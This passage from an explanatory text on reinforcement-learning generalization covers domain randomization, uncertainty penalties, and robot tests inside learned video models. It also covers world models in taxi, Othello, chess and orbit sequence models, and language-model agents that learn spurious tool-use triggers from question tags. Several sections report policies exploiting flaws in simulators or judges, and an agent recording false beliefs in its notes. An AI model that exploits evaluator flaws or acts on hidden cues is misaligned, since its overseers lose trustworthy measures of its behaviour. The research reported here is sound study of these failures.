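Domain randomization rests on an assumption, which *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) writes as

P(φ_real) > 0

where φ stands for all the properties that vary between environments, φ_real for their values in the real world, and P for the distribution used in training. In other words, the real world should be one of the environments that training could have produced. Nobody can usually check this beforehand, so designers try a policy on the robot, adjust the ranges and try again.

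The assumption can fail because the list of properties is incomplete. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not vary anything related to rolling, and they suggest this as one reason their hand managed only a few rotations in a row with a ball. Their block also sometimes caught on a screw hole that did not exist in the simulator. Widening the range of friction or mass cannot prepare a policy for that, though a policy that has learned to recover from random pushes may cope better.

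*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a walking robot that failed when its designers varied the usual joint properties in simulation, such as inertia, damping and motor strength, but left out static friction, the resistance a joint has to overcome before it starts moving. After the researchers measured the joints and added static friction to the simulator, the robot still shook so badly that it could hardly stand. The policy worked on the real robot after they greatly widened the range of static friction.

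A policy may be unsafe even if the simulators it was trained in closely match reality. Suppose a delivery robot is allowed to spill its load on at most 10 per cent of trips. A fast route causes spills on 9 to 9.9 per cent of trips in the simulators, but on 10.1 per cent in reality. Training will produce a policy that takes the fast route, because that route earns more reward and stays within the limit in every simulator. *SPiDR* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which this kind of failure occurs however close the simulators are to the real environment. The failure occurs because training steers the policy towards situations where the simulators underestimate the danger.

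Very wide randomization ranges can limit a policy's performance by making it conservative. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) found this in a racing policy, though more randomization also made the policy more robust. Automatic widening of the ranges is still used as a compromise, for instance in *EigenDEXplore* (2026) to train a robot hand to turn a cube.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

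Another remedy keeps a single learned model but discourages the agent from going where the model is unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula as

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r is the reward that the model predicts for action a in state s, u measures the model's uncertainty, and λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts. The agent trains on r̃ instead of r. A common way to estimate u is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. The networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce.

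Suppose four networks predict the reward for two actions. For a familiar action, they predict 4.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 5.5, which gives a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For an unfamiliar one, they predict 4, 4, 12 and 12, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. An agent that goes by the mean picks the unfamiliar action. With λ = 1, the penalized rewards are

5 − 1 × 0.5 = 4.5 and 8 − 1 × 4 = 4

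so the agent picks the familiar action. With λ = 0.5, they are 4.75 and 6, and the agent goes back to the unfamiliar one. The switch comes at λ ≈ 0.86, and someone has to choose λ without knowing which action is really better.

*MOPO* (2020) applied this idea to learning from a fixed set of recordings and proved that the resulting policy can do about as well as any policy that keeps to states where u is small. The proof requires u to be an upper limit on the model's true error, but the estimates used in practice are rules of thumb, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out. If all four networks have learned the same false rule, their predictions will agree. In the example, if the standard deviation for the unfamiliar action were 0.5, its penalized reward would be 7.5 and the agent would choose it. Networks trained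 on recordings in which monsters never fire from a certain corner could all predict that the corner is safe.

The penalty can also be too strong. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the recordings come from an expert. The approach has nonetheless been used beyond benchmarks. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the penalty with PPO to train policies for real robots.

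### Testing robots inside learned video models

Recent learned simulators are much more detailed than the copy of *Doom*. A video model takes a picture of a scene and a robot's actions, then generates the video a camera would record next. A person or another model judges from the video whether the robot completed its task. Developers want to use such models to compare policies because testing each policy on a real robot takes a lot of time and labour.

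*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an early study, found that a video model preserved the relative ranking of different policies. The model reproduced the robot arm's movements well but was less accurate at reproducing how objects respond when the arm touches them.

Later studies compare success rates in the video model with those on real robots, usually by reporting a correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. *PlayWorld* (2026), whose model learned from a robot playing with objects on its own, reports a correlation of 0.88, based on 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 situations. That model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions. The policies therefore never had to react to a generated image, which makes the test easier than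 letting them act inside the model.

Predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If three policies succeed in 10, 30 and 50 per cent of real trials and a model predicts 60, 70 and 80 per cent, the correlation is exactly 1. The model ranks the policies correctly but badly overestimates all three success rates.

The errors tend to be optimistic. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two video models with reality on three tasks and found that both made the tasks easier, though with only 5 real trials per task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that ordinary video models sometimes show a robot completing a task after its grasp has failed. On the line that best fits its data, a policy with a true success rate of 10 per cent has a predicted rate of about 18 per cent, and one with a true rate of 90 per cent has a predicted rate of 91. Its improved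 model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the true rates in that study came from a conventional simulator, so the comparison does not directly test accuracy for real robots.

*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) identifies near misses as a particular weakness, because a small error in the robot's movement can decide whether it succeeds. The training data likely contributes to this weakness, since robot recordings mostly show successes and include few examples of a gripper closing beside an object instead of around it.

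Simulators can also rank policies in the wrong order. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies on 17 tasks inside five video models. When the video models generated video quickly, in 2 steps instead of 10, a policy called Octo ranked above one called OpenVLA in the models trained only to reconstruct images, the reverse of their order on the real robot. The order stayed correct in the models trained to capture how scenes change over time.

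Most of these comparisons use policies that were developed outside the video model and had no opportunity to learn its errors. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. The *Doom* experiment suggests how severe the misranking can be. Across its five temperatures, scores in the copy and in the real game have a correlation of about −0.91, although each temperature uses a different version of the copy.

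Training inside a video model can still help. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trained policies with RL in such a model and reported improved performance on a real robot. It also found benefits from training on new instructions and on scenes with added clutter, and from alternately improving the policy and the model.

*World-VLA-Loop* alternates in the same way, much as Ha and Schmidhuber proposed. The policy trains in the video model, the researchers record what the updated policy does in the real world, and the video model learns from those recordings. If the policy has found a trick that works only in the video, recordings of it failing can correct the video model. *VLAW* (2026) reports consistent gains from a similar loop, but it covers only five categories of task, and its model is accurate on tasks where the robot had collected new data.

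## Sequence models trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits

Ha and Schmidhuber could run their world model of *Doom* and compare it with the real game. A *sequence model* learns only to predict the next item in a list, and its training resembles behavioural cloning. It has no separate world model to run, so researchers have to look for a map of a city or a law of physics in its predictions or in the numbers inside its network.

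### How prediction could produce a map

Suppose a model receives a taxi's starting point, its destination and the turns so far, such as "north, north, east", and has to predict the next turn. Many routes lead to the same corner, and the corner alone determines which turns are legal. A model that tracks the taxi's location can therefore apply what it learned from one route to all the others, so training on prediction alone might produce a map even though the data contain none.

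Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* why accurate prediction does not prove that a model has learned how the world behind its data works. They describe a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

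They also prove that a model has fully recovered the world's rules if it predicts the exact set of legal next moves in every situation. Although other theorems link agents' success to world models, nearly perfect prediction does not guarantee a world model here. Two positions may allow the same moves now and differ only much later, so testing single moves can miss the difference.

### Three kinds of route through Manhattan

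Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 street segments, each with a direction. They produced three sets of routes:

- *Shortest paths* join the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides from 2014 (2.9 million routes).
- *Noisy shortest paths* do the same after adding random delays to the streets, with 50 different sets of delays (31 million routes).
- *Random walks* start at a random intersection and take random legal turns for a random length of up to 100. The place where the walk stops counts as its destination (91 million routes).

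The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on each set. All did well on ordinary trips. The shortest-path model found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of starting point and destination. A *linear probe*, a simple formula fitted to the network's internal numbers, identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time.

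The researchers then applied two stricter tests. The *compression* test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so the model should accept the same ones. They sampled 30 continuations after the first route, using only turns the model gave a probability above 1 per cent, and checked whether those turns also passed this threshold after the second route. The pair failed if any turn did not.

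The *distinction* test takes two routes that lead to different situations, so that some continuations are legal after the first route but not the second. *Recall* is the share of these continuations that the model accepts only after the first route. *Precision* is the share of the continuations the model accepts only after the first route that are also legal only after it.

In another test, a program sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a different legal one, as if a road were closed. The table gives all results as percentages.

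| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted next turn is legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe finds the intersection | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction, precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
| Distinction, recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid routes, random detour at 1% of turns | 69 | 52 | 99 |
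| Valid routes, random detour at 10% of turns | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Valid routes, random detour at 75% of turns | 0 | 0 | 74 |

### What the varied routes changed

A single detour seems to have usually made the shortest-path model fail. Its training routes average about 38 turns, and with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about 68 per cent of rides that long have none. The model completed 69 per cent of rides, almost the same share.

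Adding noise to the shortest-path routes did not help, probably because a taxi avoiding a slow street still heads for its destination. The training data for both shortest-path models, with and without noise, contained few examples of recovering from a wrong turn, just as a car trained to imitate good drivers may have no examples of recovering from the edge of the road. Random walks contain many wrong turns, so a model trained on them has to keep track of where the taxi is.

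The three models also differed in size and amount of training data, but these differences do not easily explain the results. The noisy shortest-path model had ten times as many routes as the shortest-path model and a network 17 times as large, but did no better. The random-walk model had the same architecture as the noisy model and less training in total, with one pass through 4.7 billion items compared with five passes through 1.7 billion. However, its data contained three times as many distinct routes, and Vafa and colleagues did not test a smaller set of random walks.

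Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later ruled out network size as the explanation more directly in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined a narrower random-walk model with about as many adjustable weights as the shortest-path model. They could identify 99.7 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy from the narrow model's internal state, compared with 12.7 per cent from the shortest-path model's. The narrow model also handled detours better than the large random-walk model.

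The random-walk model scored only 50 per cent on compression, but the test is strict. If each continuation had the same chance of failing, a 2.3 per cent chance would be enough to fail half the pairs. The score also depends on the threshold for accepting a turn. With the threshold lowered from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the model scored 79 per cent on compression and at least 97 per cent on both parts of the distinction test. At a threshold of one in a million, compression rose to 99 per cent, but recall fell to 11 per cent because the model accepted turns it should have rejected.

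### A wrong map or a lost driver

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They generated routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections and used an algorithm to reconstruct the streets. The algorithm added a false street only when a route would have been impossible on real ones. The random-walk model's map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others.

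Occasional errors might produce such a map even if the model's internal map were correct. To check this, the researchers randomly corrupted correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model was far from recovering the real street map.

Beckmann and colleagues disagree, arguing that the large random-walk model has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position on it. For each intersection, they found a characteristic pattern of activity inside the network. They then replaced the pattern for the taxi's current position with that of another intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the model's next turn was correct for the substituted position. Without the edit, it never was. The model therefore uses these patterns to choose its turns.

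The streets were harder to confirm. The researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection and then supplied a turn. For 77 per cent of streets, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other. A separate probe identified the correct next intersection in 89 per cent of cases.

The model loses track of the taxi's position because the patterns for over 4,500 intersections overlap in a small part of the network. If the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can dominate, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Random corruption does not reproduce this kind of error. When a model with a good map mistakes its position and then follows the streets of the wrong neighbourhood, the reconstruction algorithm may have to add a false street to fit the route.

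These slips are most likely when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the map test. The random-walk training set was the most varied of the three, but it was narrow in the distances it covered. A random walk tends to double back, so the training routes started only 9 moves from their destinations, whereas the test pairs were typically 32 apart.

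Beckmann and colleagues reduced the model's errors by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of routes without illegal turns rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the success rate under frequent hostile detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. More than a quarter of the routes with those detours still failed, so a weak position signal may not fully explain the failures.

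The disagreement is mainly about the random-walk model. Beckmann and colleagues found little trace of an accurate map in the two models trained on shortest paths, and they consider the choice of data the most important factor. Changing the training objective may also help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) did this with the same shortest-path data and reports that the model handled detours better.

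### Boards inside models of Othello and chess

The best-known evidence for such internal maps comes from Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip each other's pieces. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without showing it a board. Probes could still read the position of the pieces from the network. When the researchers altered this internal board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The review *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this as confirmation that the model uses the internal board.

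A follow-up paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the Othello network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" rather than black or white, and that adding a suitable vector to its activations is enough to control its moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout.

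This is consistent with the taxi study, because Vafa and colleagues tested two of the original Othello models and found the same effect of training data. The model trained on synthetic games scored 98 per cent on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored zero. When random legal moves replaced 10 per cent of the models' choices, the synthetic-game model produced a valid game 97 per cent of the time and the championship model 5 per cent. Good players avoid most legal moves, so a model trained on their games cannot easily tell bad moves from illegal ones.

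The results for chess are more mixed. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained models on random and high-quality games, then had each model play black against several kinds of opponent. The table shows the percentage of games in which models trained on ordinary next-item prediction made an illegal move.

| Training games | White moves at random | White plays the model's own preferred legal moves |
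|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4 | 41.9 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 82.3 | 51.3 |
| 10 million random | 67.3 | 17.2 |
| 16 million by people online | 10.7 | 28.7 |

Models trained on random games did better than models trained on competent play when white played the model's own preferred moves. They did worse when white moved at random, possibly because a model trained on competent play beats a random opponent quickly and so has fewer chances to make a mistake. Training on more games improved both kinds of model. None was fully reliable, and an opponent that chose the moves most likely to provoke an error succeeded in at least 97 per cent of games against every model trained on random games.

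Balogh and Jelasity also found that in most of their models, the board recovered by a probe played no causal role in predicting the next move. A probe shows that a network contains information, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a working definition of a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state. A model can meet that definition and still fail Vafa's tests, which require consistent behaviour.

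### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later derived the same orbits from a law of force that also applies to problems Kepler's ellipses cannot solve. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a sequence model trained on orbits would progress from predicting them to learning the underlying law.

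A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a list of positions over time. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

The researchers developed an *inductive-bias probe* to find out what these predictions were based on. The probe tests how a model generalises from a small amount of new data.

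1. Give every board position a label of 0 or 1 by tossing a coin.
2. Train a copy of the model further on 100 sequences of moves with the labels of the positions they reach.
3. Record the labels that this copy predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses, 100 times in all.

If the model generalises according to the board, two sequences that reach the same position should get the same label every time, and sequences that reach different positions should not agree systematically. Let φ(x) be the true position after sequence x, and m(x) the label predicted by the retrained copy. The two scores are then

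P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)] and 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

before rescaling so that 1 is perfect. Giving every sequence the same label would maximise the first score and ruin the second, so a good model needs both.

For orbits, the state consists of the planets' relative positions, relative velocities and masses. The researchers used simple linear functions of these quantities as labels and compared the transformer with a program that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

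They also retrained it to predict force directly. Newton's law gives the force between a sun and a planet as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The masses pose a difficulty, because the orbit of a light planet reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues therefore supplied two force values from each test orbit. One would be enough for a system that had learned the law. If the force is 8 units at distance 1, it must be 2 at distance 2, whatever the masses are.

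The transformer's predictions did not follow this rule. The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when applied to the program that had the true state. There is no evidence that the network computes any of the five formulas, so they are best read as signs that its predictions follow no single law.

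The failure persisted when the researchers trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where each noticeably moves the other. In a small test, they also gave three general-purpose language models from mid-2025 a planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the remaining values were poor.

### Ellipses instead of forces

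*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to design choices in the original experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network treated each bin as a separate symbol. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones, so the model had to learn from data which positions were close together. A linear probe of the finished model recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, a poor basis for calculating distances.

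In a simpler test with waves, Liu and colleagues measured how this spatial map improves with more data. Their fitted formula implies that ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. They therefore gave the network continuous coordinates instead of binned ones for a set of idealised orbits. Small errors then built up over repeated predictions, so the researchers added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors.

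The resulting model predicted orbits better than models that used bins, but what it learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, a probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, the probe recovered the force better than the shape, with an R² for force of about 0.999.

This makes sense, because two positions are too few to fit an ellipse but enough to approximate the next position from the force. If the positions are a short time Δt apart,

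r_next ≈ 2 r_now − r_before + a Δt²

where a is the acceleration caused by the sun's gravity. A network limited to two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to a.

The remedy relies on simplified data. Liu and colleagues gave the sun the same mass in every orbit, so the network had to learn the strength of its pull only once. In Vafa's data, the sun's mass varied by a factor of up to ten. A network could not infer the mass of an unfamiliar sun from two positions, so it would have to see more of the orbit. Liu and colleagues also used probes to find the force but did not repeat the retraining test, so it is unknown whether their model would apply Newton's law to a new task.

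### When an incomplete model is enough

In Liu's experiment, the models that saw more positions and represented ellipses predicted future positions more accurately than the one that represented forces. This supports the objection that such models should not be called failures, because they are trained to predict and may not need the deeper law to do it well. Similarly, on a day without road closures, the taxi model trained on shortest paths would serve a passenger better than the one trained on random walks, which has a more accurate map but tends to take indirect routes like those in its training data.

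Vafa and colleagues found that Othello models tended to group positions by their legal next moves. When they retrained a model to output the board, it often got pieces wrong, yet the incorrect board allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. On the inductive-bias probe, models tended to confuse different positions that had the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model. There it limits the harm from getting lost, because a turn that is legal at the mistaken intersection is often legal at the true one.

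Incomplete models can be useful for new tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to judge from a list of Othello moves whether black or white had more pieces. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one trained from scratch. Yet on the inductive-bias probe, the pretrained transformer was no better than the untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. Across five types of network, those with better probe scores tended to do better on such tasks, though the strength of this link varied widely by task.

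## Language-model agents that learn the wrong reason to act

The taxi, Othello and chess models only predicted the next item in a list. Developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to software that acts on what it writes. When the model writes a web query or Python code between agreed markers, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing. The model then learns through RL when to use each tool.

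In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, the model attempts each question several times. The reward is typically 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result to make everything in that attempt more or less likely. If six of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. A right attempt that included a pointless web search gets the same +0.58 as one without.

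Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, write the chance of a right answer to a question x as

P(R = 1 | x) = Σ π(T | x) P(R = 1 | x, T)

where the sum runs over the tools T, π(T | x) is the chance that the agent picks tool T, and the last factor is the chance that it is right after doing so. If searching neither helps nor hurts on some question, the last factor is the same with and without a search. The total then doesn't depend on how often the agent searches, and training gives it no reason to stop.

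### A tag that triggers web searches

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 500 factual and 500 mathematical questions. The model had a web-search tool, which helps with the factual questions, and a Python interpreter, which helps with the mathematical ones. In each training run, the researchers added one tag to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged.

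The experiments tested three tags on the factual questions. One was a line that gave the source as "WEB_INDEX_742", as if the question came from an index of web pages. Another was the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, and the third was an instruction to put the final answer between special markers. None of the tags indicates whether a question needs a search.

"Search if the question is factual" and "search if there is a tag" fit this training data equally well, like the beam rule and the carpet rule in the robot's five homes. To test which rule the agent had learned, the researchers gave it the same mathematical questions with and without the tag, which had never appeared on mathematical questions in training. Some questions came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and others from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems the agent had not trained on. The table gives the rate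 of web searches in per cent.

| Tag on factual questions in training | DeepMath, with tag | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with tag | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEB_INDEX | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| REFERENCE | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |
| Answer markers | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points, for the WEB_INDEX tag on GSM8K. Even there, the agent did not search on most tagged problems, so the question itself still affected its decision. The tags had little effect on models that had not been trained with them. The original model almost never searched on tagged mathematical questions, and agents trained on the same questions without tags searched on at most 3.9 per cent of them.

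A test that scored only final answers could easily miss this. The WEB_INDEX tag lowered the agent's accuracy on GSM8K only from 84.4 to 83.0 per cent, because the agent could ignore what it had found. The answer markers lowered accuracy more, from 93.4 to 81.6 per cent, but a search rate of 9.5 per cent is too low to explain the whole drop.

The researchers also weakened the link by adding the answer-marker instruction to some mathematical questions during training. When 20 per cent of the questions with the instruction were mathematical, it still raised searches by 11.7 points on DeepMath and 8.4 on GSM8K. At 30 per cent, the effect vanished. In CoinRun, moving the coin in only 2 per cent of levels made a large difference. One likely reason for the contrast is that an agent that runs past a moved coin loses the reward, whereas one that searches needlessly on a mathematical question usually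 keeps it, so the counterexamples do much less to correct its behaviour. The threshold is uncertain because the researchers did only one training run at each setting.

### Must an agent master a tool first?

By contrast, code tags had little effect in the equivalent experiment. The researchers marked the mathematical training questions with a Jupyter notebook header, the first line of a Python script, or the word "CODE" in brackets, then tested whether these tags triggered needless Python calls on factual questions. The largest increase was 5.2 points, for the script line, and the same line raised Python calls by 4.1 points in an agent trained without tags.

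Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence, arguing that the agent can link a tag to a tool only after it has learned to use that tool well. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent, while accuracy on held-out mathematical questions stayed between about 45 and 50 per cent.

The researchers also swapped the tags, in case the code tags were simply worse triggers. The table gives the range of changes in needless tool calls across three tags and two sets of test questions.

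| Tags in training | Needless calls tested | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Search tags on factual questions | Searches on mathematical questions | +7.7 to +39.2 |
| Code tags on mathematical questions | Python on factual questions | −0.3 to +5.2 |
| Code tags on factual questions | Searches on mathematical questions | 0.0 to +3.5 |
| Search tags on mathematical questions | Python on factual questions | −1.2 to +2.2 |

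A clear effect appeared only when the tag suited the tool and the agent had improved at the task. The third row shows that improvement alone was not enough. A notebook header predicted factual questions as reliably as WEB_INDEX did, but the agent hardly learned to respond to it. Words like "web index" had presumably appeared near searches in the model's pretraining text. Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons likewise had a tendency to peck before the experiment began.

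The evidence that competence matters is weaker. It comes from comparing one tool that the agent learned to use better with one that it did not, and the two tools also serve different kinds of question. The agent started at about 45 per cent on both kinds, so they differed in how much it improved during training. A simpler explanation may therefore be enough, which is that training can attach new behaviour to a false cue only where it changes behaviour a lot. If so, an agent that was already good at a tool before training might learn no shortcut.

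Easier mathematical problems, on which using Python raises the score during training, would provide a better test. Measuring the tag's effect at several points as the agent improves at searching would also improve the test. The existing study used one 7-billion-parameter model, 1,000 questions and one random seed per run. In the maze experiments with coloured lines and gems, changing only the seed changed which object an agent preferred.

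### A penalty for needless calls

The proposed remedy is to score each tool call as well as the answer:

r_total = r_task − 0.5 × (number of needless calls)

Here r_task is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, reads the question, the tool's name and the input the agent sent to the tool, then judges whether a competent model could have answered without it. A right answer scores 0.5 with one needless search and 0 with two, the same as a wrong answer with no calls. Necessary calls get no bonus, because a bonus could encourage the agent to make more of them.

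With this penalty, the search rate on tagged mathematical questions fell to between 0.0 and 0.3 per cent. Accuracy on tagged GSM8K questions was about 92 per cent for all three tags, higher than without the penalty.

The reason the penalty worked is less obvious, since training still included no tagged mathematical questions. The judge may have marked some searches on tagged factual questions as needless, so that the tag no longer reliably predicted that a search would be rewarded. Or the agent may have become less likely to search on any question. Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effect only on mathematical questions, so it is unclear whether the agent still searches when a factual question requires it. The judge can also make mistakes, which an agent trained against it may learn.

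### False beliefs in an agent's notes

An agent can acquire a false rule without any change to its weights. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent on separate simulated islands for 30 hours each. The agent was the coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and it controlled a body through text commands such as "place", "jump" and "throw". Its instructions described it as curious but gave it no task. Each island had platforms of various heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring.

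Every hour, the software restored the island and cleared the conversation. Only the agent's own files remained, mainly a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques. The next session began with the knowledge file and summaries of the log in the model's instructions.

Afterwards, each agent had an hour for each of four tasks. Cloos and colleagues compared the results with those of 13 beginners, agents whose notes were empty. The notes usually helped. Experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for beginners. When the task was to build the tallest tower, however, the two groups did about equally well, and two experienced agents managed only 4 blocks, fewer than any beginner.

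Agent 7, a weak tower builder, had wrongly written that placing blocks did not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. The researchers erased every mention of this belief from its files, then ran the original and edited versions five times each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers. Agent 2 had correctly noted that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes. After the researchers erased that note, the agent built an average of two five-block towers instead of six.

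A false belief can form much faster in an agent's notes than in trained weights. The Invest agents learned to go to the corner over many rewarded episodes, but an agent that keeps notes can write down a general claim after only a few observations. Agent 9 recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed. Another entry in the experiment's records attributed the ring's long flights to aerodynamics, which the simulator does not model. The agent that wrote it had compared measurements taken under different conditions.

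A false rule in the weights survives when training never penalizes it, whereas a false note survives because the agent rereads it every hour and rarely deletes what it has written. The agents' instructions also forbade deleting old entries from the event log. A belief can also keep an agent from collecting evidence against it, since an agent that thinks placing is unreliable has little reason to place blocks. The Invest agents never rediscovered the red banker for much the same reason. Agent 9 corrected its mistake only because it tried to place the rock again, from a greater height, and succeeded.

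A false belief is easier to remove from an agent's notes than from its weights. A person can read the sentence and delete it, whereas changing the weights usually takes more training in situations where the false rule loses reward. But the person has to know which sentence is false, and Cloos and colleagues knew because they had built the simulator. Deletion can also have mixed effects. Without its note on throwing in mid-jump, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire, but in a separate task it got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to placing them.

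Different agents recorded different false beliefs, so the researchers suggest letting agents share their notes, because disagreements could reveal the errors. Comparing identical copies of a trained model would not help in the same way, because they would all have the same false rule in their weights.

### From one environment to many

These remedies require someone to identify a needless call or a false note. More varied training might prevent some false rules without anyone having to name them. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that "environment scaling" can mean more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, or new environments with different rules. Adding more tasks under the same rules can leave an agent's false rule intact.

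Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two language models in one of five text environments at a time: online shopping, question answering with a search engine, crafting objects in a game, household chores, and a simple grid world called BabyAI. Skills carried over well within an environment. After the larger model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training raised the smaller model's score by an average of 51 points in the environment it trained in, and the larger model's by 41, but the average gains in the other four environments were only 3.3 and 3.4 points, respectively.

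Training in one environment sometimes lowered scores in others. After training in BabyAI, the larger model's shopping score dropped from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded from the agent's behaviour that it had come to depend on this list, which the shopping environment does not provide. That dependence can't fully explain the drop, because the smaller model went through the same training and its shopping score rose from 15.30 to 28.36.

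Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, also trained agents in one environment at a time, and saw scores in unseen environments fall as training continued. They found that agents transferred better when the training environment had more information to process and required longer plans, and that its realism mattered less. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared an agent for simulated laboratory work better than training on household chores did, although the chores look more like the laboratory tasks.

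Four environments are too few to separate such factors, so the researchers tested one factor directly. They added small amounts of irrelevant text to what the agent saw during training, which consistently improved results in unseen environments. The method resembles domain randomization.

The clearest test of whether the number of environments matters uses reasoning problems instead of tools. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote programs, which they call environments, that generate and check an unlimited supply of problems, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. They trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 others. Every model did better when trained on more environments. Since one environment can already produce endless problems, the gain did not come from having more problems, just as more episodes in the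 same five homes would not have helped the robot.

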